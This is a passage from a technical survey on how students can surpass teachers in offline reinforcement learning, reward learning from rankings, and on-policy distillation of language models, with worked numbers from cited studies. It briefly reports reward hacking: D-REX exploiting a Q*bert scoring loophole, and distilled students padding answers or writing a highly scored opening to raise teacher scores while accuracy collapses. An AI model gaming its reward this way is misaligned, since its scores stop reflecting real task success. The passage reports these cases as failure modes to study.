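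Joining episodes is harder for purely supervised methods, which learn to repeat whatever action led to a given goal and, unlike the Monte Carlo methods, do not estimate values. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that these methods should not be expected to join episodes, even with unlimited data and very large models, because they have not learned to handle starts and goals that never occur together in training. Augmenting the training data improved results. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds a step that maximizes estimated value, which brings supervised learning closer to reinforcement learning.

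### How much of the best behaviour the recordings cover

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when the extra machinery is worth using. Their analysis depends on how well the recordings cover what the best possible policy would do. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of recorded steps that consist of that action in that state. The coverage coefficient C\* is the smallest number for which

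d\*(s, a) ≤ C\* × μ(s, a)

for every state and action. If the best policy made the recordings, C\* is 1. In the original maze, the best policy from X makes two moves, so each takes up half its time. Each is also one of the four recorded moves, or a quarter of the data, which makes C\* equal to 2. If nobody had turned right at the junction, no finite C\* would exist and the guarantees below would not apply.

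Define a policy's loss as the reward it misses out on compared with the best policy. Let S be the number of states, N the number of recorded steps, and H the horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider. If no episode can earn more than 1 in total, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits on the loss are

- behaviour cloning: (C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- conservative offline reinforcement learning: √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N

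More data shrinks both terms for offline reinforcement learning, but it doesn't affect the first term for cloning. With 100 states, a horizon of 50, a C\* of 1.02 and a million recorded steps, the limit is about 0.51 for cloning and 0.08 for offline reinforcement learning. With a hundred million steps, the limit is still 0.50 for cloning but falls below 0.01 for offline reinforcement learning. With enough data, the offline learner approaches the best policy and overtakes any suboptimal teacher. These are upper limits, so a particular clone may do much better than its limit.

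If C\* is exactly 1, cloning has the lower limit, 0.005 against 0.08 for offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a loss much below SH/N in this case. A policy that copies a perfect expert already acts correctly in every state the expert visited. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the recordings, where both methods can only guess. Offline reinforcement learning therefore has no general advantage on perfect demonstrations.

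Real demonstrations are rarely perfect in this sense. People make small mistakes, and even a flawless expert's recordings give a C\* above 1 if the student starts from different positions than the expert did. Several features of a task or dataset then favour offline reinforcement learning.

If a task gives a reward only on success, a bad decision can lower the total reward by at most 1, however long the episode. The formulas above assume this. Without this assumption, the limit for cloning on expert data would grow with the square of the horizon instead of in proportion to it. For offline reinforcement learning, the main term grows only with the square root of the horizon.

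Rewards can help an offline learner when only a few states are critical, meaning that they require a precise action. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach the door, but at the door it has to steer precisely. A clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact heading everywhere, while rewards can teach an offline learner that most headings in the hall are good enough. Kumar and colleagues proved that one such method does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if an episode contains about one critical state on average and the recordings include every action in every state often enough. The advantage disappears when every step is critical, as on a cliff edge.

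Recordings of a driver who makes mistakes can include examples of getting back onto the road, which an expert who never leaves it doesn't provide, and rewards show which recoveries worked. If these noisier data cover the best policy's usual actions well enough, the upper limit on lost reward grows with the square root of the horizon for offline reinforcement learning, but with the horizon itself for cloning an equal amount of expert data. However, the setting that gives the square-root result also makes the limit larger than 1, which is more than any episode can earn. The comparison is therefore about how the methods scale, and the experiments are better evidence.

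### What happened in experiments

Kumar and colleagues ran most of their experiments with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks, each named for the steps the robot must complete. The noisy data came from a scripted expert with added noise and included failed attempts. All the datasets were the same size.

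| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The jump in the last column is much larger than the difference between methods on expert data. On the longest task, the same algorithm went from 23.5% to 85.7% when noisy recordings replaced the expert's, so the failed attempts were more useful than an equal amount of flawless recordings. A developer who has only expert recordings could get a similar mixture by running a clone of the expert and saving all its attempts, including the mistakes.

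Tuning also mattered a lot for CQL, which was usually no better than cloning without it. The researchers tuned CQL using only the recordings, but they reported cloning's best checkpoint, which gave cloning an advantage.

Results on expert data were less consistent elsewhere. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL and cloning scored 55.9% and 53.2%, respectively. When the recordings covered more varied starting positions, CQL scored 67.0% and cloning 55.2%, as the theory would suggest. In a larger maze with ordinary expert data, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. With human demonstrations of a robot hand, CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% to 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% to 86.3%), and about the same at handling a pen. The scores are averages over three training runs, which are too noisy to support strong conclusions from the smaller differences.

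Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which other researchers found cloning to be the better choice, including one by Mandlekar and colleagues on human demonstrations for robots and one by Chen and colleagues that used filtered cloning. Filtering can help a great deal when a dataset contains many complete, successful episodes, because it lowers C\* without the need to estimate any values. But it leaves fewer examples and discards good decisions in episodes that later failed. On Atari games with noisy data, CQL did significantly better than a method that estimated the recorded behaviour's values and improved on it once. That result doesn't settle how CQL compares with filtered cloning, which works differently.

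Cloning also does relatively better when developers can test only a few policies in the real environment, according to work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that Kumar and colleagues cite. Zhuang and colleagues note that developers rely on such tests to choose the settings for most offline reinforcement learning algorithms, because there is no satisfactory way to choose them from recordings alone.

Recent work hasn't shown that either cloning or offline reinforcement learning is better overall. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which cloning alone performed about as well as many popular offline methods, once the clone could represent several distinct ways of doing a task. A simpler clone trained on some agents that pass a tree on the left and others that pass it on the right might average the two paths and hit the tree. Part of the apparent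 advantage of offline reinforcement learning may therefore come from comparing it with a clone that was too simple.

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) argues that offline reinforcement learning is better suited to large datasets of mixed quality than to robotics, where people can more easily collect successful demonstrations. It also warns that penalties on unfamiliar actions can make value estimates too pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more sophisticated method can't beat cloning, the recordings may not contain enough information for reliable improvement, or the method may have overfitted its value estimates.

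### Averaging out mistakes

Recordings without rewards can also help if they come from several demonstrators who make different mistakes. Suppose three people each make a yes-or-no decision correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

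A student that learns from all three and always takes its most probable action approximates this vote. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models only the text of the games, without the board or player ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

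The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first model.) When they sampled moves from their learned probabilities, they lost this advantage over the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass those players with either method.

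Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Playing the most probable move raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most probable move is usually not a blunder.

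Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players in its training data were less diverse. They measured diversity by how evenly players' moves were spread over the legal moves in common positions, and found that it fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets and from positions common enough to measure, which excludes most middlegame positions. The researchers also distinguish removing mistakes from finding moves that no human in the data could have found.

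Demonstrators who share misconceptions can still produce a better student if each mostly records what they are good at. Suppose one cook always succeeds at bread and always fails at soup, and another does the reverse. Each succeeds at half of all dishes. If both record equal amounts of each dish, a clone that samples from the combined recordings also succeeds half the time. If nine out of ten recordings of each dish come from the cook who can make it, the clone succeeds 90% of the time. Abreu and colleagues proved that a student sampling from two demonstrators' combined behaviour can outperform them only if there is some link of this kind between what each demonstrator records and what they are good at. In their invented world, a language model reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about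 what they knew.

They also tested questions that required combining two facts known to different experts, which is similar to joining two recorded episodes. The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Writing out the intermediate fact raised this to over 60%. The model could therefore combine knowledge, but much less reliably than it could choose among experts when one of them knew the answer.

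### A better student, or only a more decisive one

Averaging also works with a single teacher, and this can make a student look better than it is. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps, and the teacher gets each step right with probability 0.9. It completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A student that learns the teacher's probabilities exactly, but always takes the most likely action, gets every step right and completes the task every time.

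The student hasn't learned anything that the teacher lacked. Its advantage comes from consistency, and the teacher would also complete every episode if it always took its most likely action. But nobody can rerun a person or an old set of recordings this way, so when the teacher is one of these, the student's advantage is real in practice.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a student can always gain in this way from a teacher that acts perfectly except for occasional random actions. The gain depends on the right action being the teacher's most likely one. Suppose that at one of the ten steps the teacher is right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. A student that samples from the teacher's probabilities completes the task about 15% of the time, but one that always takes the most likely action fails every time.

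### Recordings without rewards

Many recordings don't include rewards. One solution is to train a model to predict rewards, using the part of the data that has them, and then use it to label the rest. This assumes the predictions remain accurate on the unlabelled recordings, which may show quite different behaviour.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving every unlabeled step a reward of zero often works well. When a task rewards only success, zero is correct for most steps, and the recordings still show where each action leads. In the maze, if only the failed episode from X lacked rewards, zeros would be the correct labels, and the learner could still join that episode to the successful one. But if only the successful episode lacked rewards, the zeros would remove the only evidence of where the goal is. The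 method therefore needs labeled data that already contain enough success. Yu and colleagues also found that weighting recordings differently reduces the bias from incorrect zeros.

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that data without rewards can reduce uncertainty about where actions lead, but not about which outcomes are good. Its method learns a reward function from the labeled data and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the prediction is uncertain, so that the student doesn't pursue rewards that may not exist.

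### Having the teacher fill in the actions

A teacher can also label recordings made by others. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) describes datasets in which the states come from various policies, and an expert policy or a human annotator labels each state with the action to take. The student then clones these actions. Data from a mediocre agent that gets into trouble is useful because it includes situations that the teacher can label but would never have reached itself.

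This assumes that the teacher's advice is good in those unfamiliar situations. It also applies the teacher's guidance more broadly without correcting it. If the teacher was itself trained by offline reinforcement learning on the same recordings, its labels can pass on improvements learned from rewards. A teacher can also label or score the student's own attempts, but this requires new interaction with the environment.

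### Learning from rankings

Someone who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to tell which of two attempts is better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings in a method called T-REX. The method needs only recordings of the attempts, without rewards or actions, and a rough order from worst to best.

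T-REX trains a network to assign a reward to each state. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards it gives to attempts A and B, the model's probability that B is better is

e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

With totals of 2 and 3, this is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities match the rankings. The student then uses reinforcement learning in the environment to maximize the learned reward. If the reward captures what made the better attempts better, the student can improve further in the same way and surpass the best recorded attempt.

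The researchers trained T-REX on 12 ranked attempts at each of eight Atari games. It beat the best attempt in seven of them, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. In Hero it scored zero, while the best attempt scored 13,235. These scores come from the best of three training runs, with the attempts ranked by their true scores. When online workers ranked the attempts instead, ordering between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

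The method relies on the learned reward staying accurate for behaviour better than any in the recordings, which is hard to check in advance. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner. T-REX also isn't purely offline, since the Atari students practised for 50 million frames after learning the reward. *TROFI* (2025) adapts the idea to offline reinforcement learning by ranking part of a recorded dataset and learning a reward function from the ranked part.

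Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need to supply rankings as well. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone take random actions increasingly often. It assumes that more random actions mean worse performance, ranks the resulting attempts on that basis, and continues as T-REX does. This requires the clone to start out clearly better than random.

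They also proved a sufficient condition for the student to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy must be greater than

g + 2e/(1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and g measures how far the student's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, the reward error counts 200 times, so an error of only 0.001 per state uses up 0.2 of the shortfall. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one.

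D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again judged by the best of three runs. It scored 973 in a simulated running task, against 188 for the best demonstration, and 95 against 59 in Breakout. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. In Q\*bert it scored 22,544 against 850, but it did so through a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Without Q\*bert, its average gain over the best demonstration across the Atari games was 39%.

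Random actions disrupt a demonstrator's bad habits as well as its skills. If a demonstrator always takes the same unnecessary detour, the detour will be most common in the least noisy attempts. D-REX ranks those attempts highest, so the learned reward may well favour the detour.

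## Teachers that correct the student's own attempts

Recordings cover only the situations that somebody reached while making them, and a student acting for itself soon reaches others. On-policy distillation has the teacher advise the student in those situations. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts some tasks, choosing every action itself.
2. At each situation the student reached, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next action. For a language model, the action is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
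3. Training moves the student's probabilities in those situations towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student makes new attempts.

The teacher scores the student's attempts but generates none of its own, and the basic method doesn't use whether an attempt succeeded. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token. Others score only the token the student generated, using log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

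### Learning to recover from mistakes

Suppose a cloned student makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations like those in the demonstrations, and that its first mistake leaves it lost in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task. On a 100-step task it then spends about 37 steps lost on average, while a student that recovered immediately would average one bad step. On a 200-step task the cloned student spends about 114 steps lost, so doubling the task's length roughly triples the number of lost steps. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Follow the Teacher* that written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this problem because an early deviation changes every later step.

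On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover. This works only if the teacher's feedback is good in those situations. Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026) warn in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* that a teacher may become unreliable when it continues from a student's error.

The benefit of on-policy distillation over cloning varies a lot. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested both on competition mathematics. The student began at 15.4%. Cloning the teacher's solutions raised its score to 35.1% and on-policy distillation raised it to 42.6%, while the teacher scored 59.7%. When the teachers were the same size as the student, on-policy distillation led by only about two points (46.4% against 44.3%).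 Cloning did slightly better in the coding experiments in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at 59.7% against 58.7%.

Letting the student act means it trains on the states it reaches itself, but it still learns to match the teacher's probabilities, as in cloning. If a student surpasses its teacher under plain on-policy distillation, further training should therefore tend to pull it back toward the teacher.

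### Passing the teacher and falling back

Zhong and colleagues found that a student's performance can rise to a peak and then fall during distillation, which they called distillation overshoot. Their small Gemma student peaked at 82.8% on the ALFWorld household tasks and ended at 73.7%, compared with its teacher's 68.9%. A Qwen student rose from 11.6% to 86.1% and ended at 80.7%, barely above its teacher's 80.0%. The rise and fall appeared in 9 of 11 runs across several versions of on-policy distillation. The rise does not always take a student past its teacher, and the Gemma student never surpassed its teacher in the ScienceWorld experiments.

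The explanation is that training repairs the student's weak decisions and erodes its good ones at the same time. Both effects come from one formula. The gradient of the imitation loss with respect to a token's raw score is

p − q,

and training moves the score in the opposite direction. A token's score therefore rises when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and falls when the teacher finds it less likely. Whether the attempt succeeded makes no difference.

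In one episode, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Over 15 updates, the probability it gave to "go to microwave" rose from below 0.0001 to 0.87. The probability of "heat apple", which was also a correct action, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it only 0.076. Both actions were now likely enough that the student completed the task.

Zhong and colleagues' two-decision model, in which success peaks at 82.0% before sinking to the teacher's level, works the same way. Each probability changes at the speed

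r · p(1 − p)(q − p),

where r is that decision's update rate. The teacher's q is 0.83 for both decisions. For the weak decision, which starts at 0.10, the part after r is about 0.066. For the strong one, which starts at 0.99, it is about −0.0016, because p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to one. Even with equal rates, the weak decision would start out improving about 41 times as fast as the strong one declined. The example also sets r to 1 for the weak decision and 0.025 for the strong one.

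The researchers proved that a student in this model overshoots if it starts out worse than the teacher overall but better at one decision, and if r·q(1 − q) is larger for the weak decision than for the strong one. They also proved that a student with no initial advantage at either decision can never pass its teacher. However, the model assumes the difference in rates and doesn't explain why a real network would have it.

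### Evidence from individual decisions

To check the explanation, Zhong and colleagues took fixed actions from successful attempts and recomputed their probabilities every five updates. Around the Qwen student's peak, the average probability of actions the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. The probability of actions the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates.

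Erosion began well before the peak. Of the strongly disfavoured actions in successful attempts at update 11, 82.7% had lost at least half their probability by update 15. Task success still rose from 52.1% to 86.1% over those four updates because the benefit of repair outweighed the harm from erosion. After the peak, repair continued but no longer offset erosion. Summed across tasks, the student's gains in success were equivalent to 85.7 tasks and its losses to 100.7.

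The Qwen student solved 25 tasks at its peak that it failed at the end. In each successful attempt, the researchers found the action whose probability later fell most. The teacher disfavoured 92% of these actions, and in 96% of cases the probability had halved by the time the student first failed the task. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because picking the action that fell most guarantees a large fall. The difference between lost and retained tasks is more convincing. The median fall was 41-fold in the tasks the student lost and 7-fold in those it kept solving. Many of the tasks it kept solving could also be solved another way.

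After the peak, success on tasks that the teacher never solved fell by 27.4 points for Qwen and 22.1 for Gemma, while success on tasks that it always solved hardly changed. No single stopping point could have kept all of the gains, because the Gemma student peaked at different times on different types of task. It was best at examining objects under a lamp after 15 updates, with 74.2% success, and then fell to 28.0%, well below the teacher's 46.2%. It was best at cooling and heating tasks after 30 updates and stayed at that level.

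### Protecting successful choices

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD), adds information about whether each attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, if the teacher gives an action a lower probability than the student does, training ignores the teacher on that action. It also raises that action's probability if it is below 0.5. In all other cases, the student learns from the teacher as usual.

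The Gemma student finished at 88.9% and the Qwen student at 91.0%, both above the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from ordinary distillation. Most of the gain came from ignoring the teacher at the right moments, which on its own brought Gemma to 87.0%. Raising the probability of successful actions while still training on the teacher's signal at those moments gave 72.6%, slightly worse than making neither change. In a simplified model with one decision, where the teacher pulls an action's probability towards 0.16 and the push raises it towards 0.5, the student settles at 0.4, still below the intended minimum.

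Unlike ordinary distillation, SPOD uses information about which attempts succeeded, and this alone might explain part of its advantage. Two comparisons suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, used the same success signal without a teacher. With the Qwen student, it averaged 60.3% across three sets of tasks, compared with 65.7% for SPOD. When the researchers kept the teacher everywhere but also trained the student to repeat its own successful actions, the student reached 84.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 91.0% with SPOD.

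A successful attempt can contain useless actions, and SPOD protects those too. SPOD also depends on a reliable report of success, which household simulations provide but many real tasks don't.

### Using the teacher as a direction

Another way to avoid being pulled back is to change the target. Suppose developers made the teacher by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, and that model is still available. The difference between the two shows what the training changed, and a student can follow that change further than the teacher did. In terms of raw scores, the new target is

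student's starting score + λ × (teacher's score − earlier model's score).

Yang and colleagues call their version ExOPD, short for on-policy distillation with reward extrapolation. In its simplest form, the student starts as a copy of the earlier model. The student's target matches the teacher when λ is 1 and goes beyond it when λ is larger. Suppose there are two possible actions, and training the teacher raised the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.8. With λ = 1.25, the target probability is about 0.85. If training had instead lowered it to 0.2, the target would be about 0.15, so the method exaggerates the teacher's errors as well as its improvements.

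Task success affects the student's training only through the teacher, which was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The method relies on most of the changes from that training being improvements. On four sets of competition problems, ExOPD averaged 48.0%, against 46.0% for the teacher. To test whether the teacher had just stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues trained it for another 100 steps, which raised its average to 46.9%. The student had needed only 50 steps of distillation.

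With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Extrapolation also does not make up for a large gap in ability. The student distilled from the 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 45.3% with ExOPD, better than with plain distillation but still 14 points below the teacher. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) used ExOPD on models that activate only some of their components for each token. Each teacher was a copy of the student that activated more components and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The students often outperformed these teachers, despite using less computation per token.

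Yu and colleagues' method, weak-to-strong on-policy distillation (W2S-OPD), lets a student learn from models smaller than itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student using two 4-billion-parameter models, an expert trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and a model without that training. The method subtracts the second model's scores from the expert's and adds the difference to the student's own scores to form the training target. The subtraction removes much of what the two small models have in common, including the limits of their size. Starting from the student's own scores keeps the target close to what the student already does. The student averaged 51.8% on mathematics, against 48.8% for the small expert. On coding it improved but stayed just below the expert, at 60.9% against 61.5%.

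Here too, the success signal comes from the small expert's earlier training. But the researchers also tried a pair of ordinary models without such training, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. These scored 14.9% and 1.7% on mathematics, both below the student's initial 17.0%, yet the student still rose to 23.0%. The only added signal was the difference between the larger model and the smaller one. The student gained much less from this pair than from the expert.

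In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took the direction from the student instead. They first showed that a teacher's disagreements with its student are often about style. On mathematics answers, the average disagreement was 3.5 times as large for tokens related to wording and formatting as for mathematical tokens. Much of the training in plain distillation therefore goes toward making the student write like the teacher.

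Student-Delta On-Policy Distillation (SD-OPD) compares the current student with the raw pretrained model it came from, to find which tokens later training has made more or less likely. It strengthens those changes only where the teacher would move the student in the same direction, and the size of each change determines how strongly it is reinforced. The method uses no task reward.

An 8-billion-parameter student began at an average of 37.03% on six mathematics tests. Plain distillation raised its average to 65.74%, ExOPD to 67.04% and SD-OPD to 76.11%, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.82%. The SD-OPD student outscored the teacher on four of the six tests. In the other four teacher-student pairings that Fang and colleagues tried, SD-OPD beat plain distillation by about 8 to 10 points, but the student's average stayed below the teacher's.

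The teacher's part is essential, because without it a smaller student reinforced its own habits until it scored zero on every test, with answers of 5 to 13 tokens. In a separate check by Fang and colleagues, ExOPD beat plain distillation in four pairings but did worse with a teacher from a different model family, at 44.40% against 50.65%.

The table lists the clearest cases in which a student outperformed its teacher. The tests and models differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

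| Method and task | Student at start | Plain on-policy distillation | New method | Teacher | Task success used to train the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOD, household tasks | 16.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% | 68.9% | Yes |
| ExOPD, mathematics | 15.4% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 46.0% | No |
| W2S-OPD, mathematics | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% | 48.8% | No |
| SD-OPD, mathematics | 37.0% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 73.8% | No |

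In every row, most of the improvement over the starting student came from plain distillation. The mathematics figures are average success rates on a single attempt, so they don't show whether distillation lets the student solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts.

### Letting task success decide

A teacher may recommend a step that it could follow up on but the student can't. Suppose the student has a 40% chance of solving a problem from its present position. The teacher recommends an elegant substitution, which would lower that chance to 25%. Plain distillation would still train the student to make the substitution, even though a clumsier step would raise its chance to 60%.

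To measure how often this happens, Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 of a student's answers to reasoning problems, found the token in each where student and teacher disagreed most, and replaced it with the token the teacher rated most likely. The student then finished the answer by itself. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Following the teacher at these points therefore brought no net benefit, though some of the reversals may be chance, since the student wrote the rest of each answer afresh.

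Their method, Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD), weights each of the teacher's actions by its advantage. The advantage is the student's chance of success if it takes that action and then continues alone, minus its chance if it chooses its own next action. In the example, the substitution has an advantage of −0.15 and the clumsier step has an advantage of +0.20.

Measuring advantages directly would require the student to finish the task again after every alternative. AOPD instead estimates their effect from ordinary attempts:

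- If an attempt did better than the student's other attempts at the same problem, training reinforces its tokens, especially those that the teacher also found likely. It discourages the alternatives that the teacher preferred.
- If the attempt did worse, training does the opposite.

This method uses task success throughout, which makes it possible for the student to exceed the teacher. Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that a small enough update of this kind never lowers the student's expected reward, even if the student and teacher start out identical. The proof covers an idealized update, not the training of a real network. They also proved that adding a reward to ordinary imitation gives no such guarantee, because the imitation part can still pull the student towards actions that lower its reward.

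AOPD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 14.7% to 35.0%. Two versions of plain distillation reached 32.1% and 32.6%, and GRPO reached 22.3%. The AOPD student probably did not exceed its teacher, because Fang and colleagues measured what appears to be the same teacher model at 58.75% on that competition.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an even smaller role. Its method, OPRD, first computes the update that reinforcement learning would make from task success alone. It then finds the direction in which reinforcement learning moved the teacher, and enlarges the part of the student's update that lies along that line.

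Suppose the student's update is (3, 4), the teacher's direction is (1, 0), and the method doubles the component of the update along that direction. The result is (6, 4). If the student's update is (−3, 4), the result is (−6, 4), and the student moves away from the teacher faster than it would alone. If the update from task success is zero, the teacher adds nothing. The teacher can therefore speed up learning but never becomes a target that limits the student.

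OPRD students reached their weaker teachers' level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO and then surpassed it. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter student learned from four 4-billion-parameter specialists and outperformed all of them. The students surpass their teachers through their own reinforcement learning, which a developer could also run without a teacher, but more slowly.

### Why a stronger teacher may teach worse

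If a teacher's advice has to suit the student, the teacher with the best test score is not always the best choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a way to check. Let the student make many attempts and sort them into correct and incorrect ones. For each attempt, average log q − log p over its tokens. Then

informativeness = average for correct attempts − average for incorrect attempts.

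If the teacher's scores average −0.1 on correct attempts and −0.3 on incorrect ones, informativeness is +0.2, and the scores favour correct attempts. If the averages are reversed, the teacher steers the student towards incorrect attempts, however well the teacher performs on its own. Calculating informativeness requires knowing the correct answers. The value also changes as the student learns, so measuring it only at the start isn't enough.

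Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had only been pretrained. Two ordinary teachers had informativeness close to zero, and the student improved quickly with them before levelling off. The strongest teacher, with 4 billion parameters and extra reinforcement learning, averaged 65.4% across seven mathematics tests, but its informativeness stayed negative. A weaker teacher, with 1.7 billion parameters and the same kind of extra training, averaged 50.2%, and its informativeness rose from negative to positive. Under plain distillation, the student averaged 28.1% with the weaker teacher and 26.7% with the stronger one.

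The gap is modest, and it shrinks to half a point (28.6% against 28.1%) when training caps extreme scores. The paper's text describes a worse result, with the stronger teacher's student staying near 2% on one competition, but its results table gives 13.5% for that student. Four teachers are too few to establish that informativeness predicts good teaching. More of the correct attempts come from easy problems, so the measure could partly reflect which problems are familiar to the teacher. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would be a fairer test.

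When the student had already been through further training, it was the stronger teacher that produced the slightly better student. Averaged over four competitions, its student scored about 34.4%, compared with 33.4% for the weaker teacher's student. The weaker teacher also scored 33.4%, while the stronger one scored 54.0%. A developer could therefore report that a student had caught up with its teacher by choosing the weaker teacher, even though the stronger one produced a better student.

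Ardywibowo and colleagues described an ideal teacher for a given student. A teacher is ideal if, in every situation, log q − log p equals the action's advantage for that student divided by a positive constant, plus an amount that is the same for all actions. Here q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and student give the action. Such a teacher favours actions that help this particular student and otherwise stays close to what the student would do. One imitation step then points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step.

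A teacher that has seen the solution can be far from this ideal. It might write down the answer with almost no working, which would teach a student without the solution to guess. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore train the teacher along with the student, rewarding it for correct answers and penalizing it for diverging from the student's probabilities. On one set of mathematics problems, this method matched GRPO's accuracy while generating one-thirteenth as many tokens, without directly rewarding the student's own attempts.

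Even a well-chosen teacher's scores can mislead, because a student may learn to raise them without solving more problems. Wang and colleagues saw some students do this by padding their answers. Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −20 in total, or −0.2 per token. Adding 900 filler tokens that each score zero raises the average to −0.02 per token. Other students learned to write an opening sentence that the teacher scored highly and then stop. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy collapsed.

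### Choosing a checkpoint

Neither the imitation loss nor the teacher's scores show when a student is at its best, so developers have to test it on tasks. They should save many checkpoints, run each one and the teacher on the same tasks, and choose a checkpoint using tasks kept apart from the final test. Measuring the Gemma student only at the end would have shown it 4.8 points above its teacher and missed its earlier lead of 13.9 points.

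Keeping the tasks apart matters because the best of many measurements is usually a lucky one. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 75%, and each attempts 274 tasks once, as many as in the ALFWorld evaluation. Each measured rate would typically be off by about 2.6 points by chance. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten would average about 79%. Real checkpoints face the same tasks and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the student's score relative to the teacher's, which comes from a single measurement.

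Zhong and colleagues chose their peak checkpoints using the evaluation results and labeled them as such. The 82.8% is therefore good evidence that overshoot happens, but a slightly optimistic estimate of what a developer could obtain. They also tried stopping when success on the training tasks first dipped. For Gemma on ALFWorld, this rule selected the same 82.8% checkpoint, but for Qwen it selected one at 79.8%, below both the 86.1% peak and the 80.7% reached at the end of training. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of tasks is safer than relying on the first dip.

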